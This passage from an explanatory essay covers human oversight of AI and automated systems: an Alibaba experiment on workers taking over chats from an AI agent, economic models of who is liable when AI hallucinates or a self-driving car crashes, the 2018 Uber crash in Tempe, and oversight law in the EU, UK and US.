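| Customer's anger or frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.928 | +6.0 points |
| Worker's own decision | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.524 | −3.2 points* |
| No takeover | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.858 | −0.6 points* |

\* Could be chance, although the evidence for the fall in repeat contacts after workers' own decisions is borderline (p < 0.1).

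When workers took over a chat after a technical failure, they fixed the problem as well as if they had handled the whole chat, but took longer. They did much worse when the customer was already angry. Ratings for takeovers that workers started themselves fell in between, and these takeovers may have reduced repeat contacts.

Wang and colleagues read the percentage changes in chat length directly from the coefficients of a regression on the logarithm of length, which works well only for small changes. The correct figures are about 50% longer for chats with angry customers and about 48% shorter for those without a takeover.

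Timing probably explains part of the difference between takeovers. The software usually detected anger late in the chat, while takeovers that followed technical failures or that workers chose came much earlier. Wang and colleagues also think workers gave up on angry customers. Workers sent these customers 8.9 messages on average, compared with about ten in other takeovers, and showed less initiative in solving the problem, though just as much empathy. They also wrote 43% of the exchanges, compared with 65% after technical failures. This is weaker evidence of low effort, because they took part in almost as many exchanges as in other takeovers and their share was lower mainly because the AI agent had talked for longer before they arrived.

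Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the agent, but which customers became angry wasn't random. Wang and colleagues therefore matched chats on 12 characteristics, including the type of problem, the tone of the first message and the worker's record. Even so, a chat with an angry customer could be matched to one that began similarly but stayed calm. Some of the angry customers would have lost their temper with a person too, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm the agent did. Workers may also have chosen to take over chats that were easier to rescue.

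The low ratings for chats without a takeover are harder to explain, because these chats went smoothly enough that neither the software nor the supervisor stepped in. Customers came back about as often as they did after talking to a person, so the AI agent seems to have solved their problems. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked its style.

If each group is weighted by its size, chats without a takeover also account for about two-thirds of the fall in ratings, and those with angry customers for less than a fifth. Wang and colleagues recommend detecting anger earlier. If that made takeovers with angry customers as successful as the ones workers started themselves, the average rating on the agent's chats would rise by only about 0.03 points, while making the agent more pleasant to talk to could raise it far more.

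Alternatively, a person can talk to customers while an AI helps. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and Narayandas in which this made replies faster and improved some customers' mood. It worked poorly when customers were already unhappy about an earlier failure, so angry customers are hard to placate under either arrangement.

The agent dates from 2024, and current AI models are much more capable. A repeat of the experiment would probably find fewer technical failures, though customers might still prefer a person. The original experiment also lasted only 17 days, too short to show whether supervisors would become careless or burn out.

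Wang and colleagues don't report effects on workers' stress or earnings, or on how many workers Alibaba needed. Chat length measures the customer's time but not the worker's effort, because workers typically handled about three chats at once. Only 17% of chats received a rating. A customer who gave up in frustration and didn't come back would not count as a repeat contact.

Alibaba could instead have some workers only supervise the agent. Wang and colleagues expect that these workers would notice trouble sooner, but might become less familiar with ordinary customer problems and exhausted from dealing with so many angry customers. The firm could also lose the improvement in other chats. If it did, specialising would lower average ratings even if the supervisors repaired all the damage on eligible chats, because they would recover 0.024 points and the firm would lose 0.086. Specialising would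 compare better if the agent handled most of the chats instead of 6%.

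## Who should pay when a takeover fails?

A firm that bears only part of the harm from its AI's failures has too little reason to pay for checks, and it may launch the AI too early. Suppose a robotaxi company can spend $2 million on extra testing that would prevent $5 million of harm from crashes. If it must pay for all the harm, it will do the testing. If victims and their insurers bear 70%, testing saves the company only $1.5 million, so it skips the testing and launches too early, leaving society $3 million worse off. The same applies to a driver's attention. If a look at her phone is worth 50 cents to her and adds $2 of expected harm, but she would bear only 40 cents of it, she will look.

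When a failed takeover harms other people, economists call that harm an externality. Courts and lawmakers can reduce it by making whoever caused the harm pay for it. This is harder when a person backs up an AI, because the developer could have made the failure less likely and the operator could have caught it. If one of them pays for everything, the other has less reason to be careful.

### A model of developer and operator liability

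De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, analyse this problem for a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, who takes advice from an AI. Their model has four steps:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on making the AI more accurate than existing technology, and sets a price. Buyers can't see how much it spent.
2. The professional decides whether to buy the AI. If she does, it recommends either a safe option or a risky one, such as surgery.
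3. She can pay to check the recommendation. A check exposes some hallucinations (recommendations based on false information) but not all.
4. She chooses an option. The risky one benefits her but may harm a client, which would also damage her reputation.

If the operator is liable, she compensates the client, so she takes the full harm into account and checks whenever a check is worthwhile. But the developer has no reason to improve the AI, because buyers won't pay more for accuracy they can't see and the operator pays for the failures.

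If the developer is liable, it spends money on accuracy to reduce the compensation it pays. But the professional has less to lose from bad advice, so she usually checks less and takes more risks.

Operator liability can therefore be the better rule only if it gets the operator to check. If she wouldn't check under either rule, operator liability just removes the developer's reason to improve the AI. Developer liability might still make her reckless, but a developer that expects this can set a price she won't pay.

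De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with a risky option that is worth 4 units to the professional but has a 30% chance of doing 20 units of harm to the client and 4 to the professional's reputation. A check costs 0.2 units and exposes 80% of hallucinations. Accuracy means the share of recommendations based on sound information. The rest are right half the time, by luck. The table applies their formulas to three starting levels of accuracy. The total gain is everyone's benefits minus harm, the cost of checking and the cost of development.

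| Accuracy of existing technology | Operator pays: does she check? | Operator pays: total gain | Developer pays: improved accuracy | Developer pays: total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Yes | 0.81 | 55% | 0.60 |
| 80% | Yes | 2.04 | 89% | 2.19 |
| 90% | No | 2.36 | 98% | 2.60 |

With these values, she does no checking if the developer pays. Operator liability is better until existing technology reaches about 65% accuracy, after which developer liability is better. A country might therefore start by making operators liable and switch to developers as the AI improves.

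In this model, the rule with the larger total gain isn't always the safer one. At 80%, switching to developer liability raises the chance of harm from 0.6% to 1.6%, but it also raises the total gain because the professional saves the cost of checking and takes more of the risks that turn out well. Someone who thinks 20 units understates the client's injury would want to switch later.

Good supervision can also make the AI worse by weakening the developer's incentive to improve it. If the developer is liable but the professional still checks the AI's output to protect her reputation, the developer pays only for the failures she misses. If she catches 80% of hallucinations, improving accuracy saves the developer a fifth as much as it would if she never checked.

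De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the operator pay unless she checked, in which case the developer pays. This encourages checking, but it can lead her to check too much, because even a pointless check protects her from liability. A court also has to be able to tell whether she checked, and sometimes what she found. If clicking "approve" counted as a check, she could avoid liability without reviewing anything.

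If buyers could see how accurate the AI was, operator liability would give the best result on both counts, because the developer could charge more for a better product. This is a reason to make companies publish failure and intervention rates, which the robotaxi companies refused to give Senator Markey.

The model assumes that whoever is liable can afford to pay. A hospital usually can, but a test driver on an hourly wage can't compensate a family for a death. So for most workers, the "operator" in the model is better understood as their employer. The model also assumes that the professional has time to check, which a driver may not have.

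### Do other drivers take less care?

Liability also affects people outside the automated system. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models a manufacturer that chooses how cautious to make its self-driving cars, and human drivers who then decide how carefully to drive around them. In the model, the two sides split the cost of a crash according to how careful each was.

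As self-driving cars become more common, the manufacturer faces more crashes and makes its cars more cautious. Human drivers take advantage of this and drive less carefully around them, though they remain as careful as before around other human drivers. This continues until about 70% of cars drive themselves. Beyond that, the manufacturer spends slightly less on sensors and human drivers become slightly more careful again.

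Total crashes still fall throughout. In the main version of the model, the chance of a crash when a self-driving car meets a human driver is:

1/(10*a* + 10*h* + 1)

Here *a* is the car's level of care and *h* is the driver's. For example, if *a* rises from 0.8 to 1.2 while *h* falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the chance falls from 7.1% to 6.3%. The driver's drop in care cancels half of the car's improvement.

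A measure that looks safer can also increase crashes. When Di and colleagues modelled separate lanes for self-driving cars, the manufacturer no longer had to account for human drivers and made its cars less cautious. Total crashes were higher than in mixed traffic until about 60% of cars were self-driving, although the total cost to society was always lower.

These percentages come from invented cost functions and are not forecasts. The model also covers fully automated cars, in which nobody takes over. But a driver who relies on her own car to be careful has a similar incentive, and the Autopilot drivers who learned how long they could look away seem to have responded to that incentive.

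### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the car failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the car, the driver and the company did.

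The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her first as a vehicle, then as either an unknown object or a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the driver take over. By the end of that second the car couldn't avoid her, and Uber hadn't allowed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision.

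Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass of the same spot. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with about one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time. That is enough for most test drivers, who took just over a second on average in recorded takeovers.

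Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no sign of this. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

The NTSB gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed:

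- About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator had to watch the road and also record events on the tablet.
- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.
- Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations of 20 versions of the crash, this braking avoided Herzberg in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
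- Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed, according to the NTSB.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms 11 days after the crash, as Vanian reported in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (2018). The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the criminal case to another county. In March 2019, that county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Fortune (2019) reported that she also said the police should investigate Vasquez further.

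Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee.

### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. Blaming the operator protects the technology and its maker.

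Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged over the Tempe crash, though she hadn't written the software, disabled the Volvo's automatic braking or decided that one operator was enough. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance.

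The opposing view is that an operator who neglects a clear duty should be held responsible. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and could dismiss operators for it. Although operators can't easily avoid losing concentration after a long, dull shift, they can choose not to stream a television show. If they never faced consequences for this, more of them would probably do it, and pedestrians would bear the risk.

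A fair test is whether an attentive person with the same information and the same time could have prevented the harm. Vasquez probably could have, so she was not a pure example of a moral crumple zone. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado is a better example, because they had little time and little information other than the computer's mistake.

But holding Vasquez responsible doesn't excuse Uber. A company can predict that some operators will stop watching, even if it can't know which ones. Uber had 40 test cars in Tempe. If all of them were on the road and each operator watched properly 99% of the time, there would still be about a one-in-three chance at any moment that at least one wasn't watching. Uber could have reduced the danger from all of them with emergency brakes that worked, a second operator or regular reviews of the recordings. Punishing one driver mainly deters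 other drivers, who control none of those measures.

Uber did bear some costs, since it paid a settlement and ended its testing in Arizona. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and monitored operators' attention in real time. The threat to its business therefore seems to have changed its behaviour without a criminal conviction. But the settlement was confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Uber paid anything close to the full cost of the death.

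### Juries that divide the blame

A civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault, as a federal jury in Miami did in August 2025 over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

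The jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, and said it would appeal.

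If Tesla paid only its 33% share after every such crash, it would have too little reason to prevent the next one. The punitive damages raised its bill to almost twice the entire loss. That would be excessive if victims always won, but in 2023 two California juries decided in Tesla's favour in Autopilot cases. If Tesla paid this much after about half of such crashes and nothing after the rest, its average bill would roughly equal the loss.

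Juries are an unpredictable way to reach that average. The legal scholar Steven Shavell has proposed a more systematic rule for a future in which all cars drive themselves. Each party to a crash would pay the state for the whole loss, instead of paying the other party. Di and colleagues describe this as effectively a tax on accidents. Each party would have the full incentive to prevent crashes, but victims would need insurance to be compensated.

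Criminal courts have so far dealt mainly with drivers. According to NHPR, a California driver faced manslaughter charges in 2022 because his Tesla had run a red light on Autopilot in 2019 and killed two people. The case was believed to be the first such felony prosecution of a driver using partial automation.

### Oversight law in the EU, the UK and the US

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent bad oversight before it does harm. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act at least puts these duties on those who control the design and the staffing.

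However, Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate or specify who compensates a victim. Most cars fall outside it because the EU regulates them separately. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

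Compensation in the EU depends on other laws. According to De Chiara and colleagues, the revised Product Liability Directive covers AI systems and makes producers liable for defective products even if the victim can't prove negligence. The EU withdrew a separate proposal that would have presumed operators at fault for a broad range of damage. European rules therefore tend to hold developers liable, which is the better rule in the model once the technology is accurate enough that checking adds little.

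The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat more directly. If the government has authorised a car as self-driving and the system is on, that person generally can't be guilty of an offence for how the car drives. The company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. Under an earlier law, the car's insurer compensates victims and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

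The protection has limits. If the car asks the driver to take over and she doesn't do so within the time allowed, she becomes responsible for what happens next. If she does take over, she is responsible for her driving, even if she hasn't yet regained steady control. The Act wouldn't have protected Vasquez, because her car was still a prototype. It also doesn't protect someone supervising a Level 2 car, though it restricts the marketing of such cars as self-driving.

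The United States has no single rule for who pays. Federal regulators set safety standards for vehicles, while the states decide who counts as the driver and how injury claims work. In a Level 2 car, the human is the driver, and the manufacturer pays only if a court finds fault with the product or its marketing. For driverless cars, states are starting to hold companies responsible. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law with nobody at the wheel.

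In 2019, the NTSB recommended that federal regulators require companies to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, before testing on public roads. The assessments would include how companies planned to keep operators attentive. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for not creating a safety-focused approval process after the crash. Rules like these would have addressed Uber's staffing and camera reviews before anyone died, whereas compensation is paid only after the harm is done.

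Contracts can also shift responsibility. De Chiara and colleagues note that some AI developers tell users to verify the output, which may reduce the developers' liability. Microsoft has done the opposite for copyright by promising to protect paying customers who are sued over material its AI generated. Such a promise gives the developer a reason to prevent the failure, whereas a disclaimer shifts that incentive to the user, who may be unable to check the output.

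### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms in a 2022 survey. Some banned fully automated decisions, while others required that officials be free to overrule the algorithm or have meaningful input. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it anyway makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. He also argues that the policies let agencies and developers shift responsibility to front-line staff.

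A hypothetical agency's staff make 500 mistakes a year when they decide cases themselves. An algorithm would make 1,000. The agency expects reviewers to catch 80% of these, which would leave 200, so it adopts the algorithm. But the reviewers catch only 14%, the same share that testers caught in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment. The public now suffers 860 mistakes instead of 500, and the agency can say that a person approved every decision.

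The liability model gives Green some support. If the law makes an operator liable but she still doesn't check, the developer loses its reason to improve the system and nobody catches the errors.

Green wants agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that newer laws already go further than the policies Green criticised. Article 14 requires human oversight and also requires the developer to give the overseer the means to understand and stop the system. That is an improvement, but an overseer with a clear display and a stop button can still miss most failures.

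In a 2023 article on "institutionalised distrust", Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable but still supports using them. He proposes rules that assume overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and so require others to check their work. This is sensible for important decisions, although the extra reviewers cost money and may also stop paying attention.

Another reply is that removing the person can be worse. The child-welfare staff who overrode faulty software had noticed errors that nobody had planned for. Someone who has lost a benefit payment may need an official who can consider facts the algorithm doesn't have. Green's approval process could also cause harm by delaying an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than the existing staff.

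These replies are good reasons to keep human oversight where it works, but they don't show that it works in a given agency. Green's demand for evidence is the most useful part of his proposal, and meeting it needn't be expensive. The agency in the example could have put 200 known errors into a set of test cases before relying on its reviewers. If they had caught only about 28, the test would have shown that the plan was unsafe.
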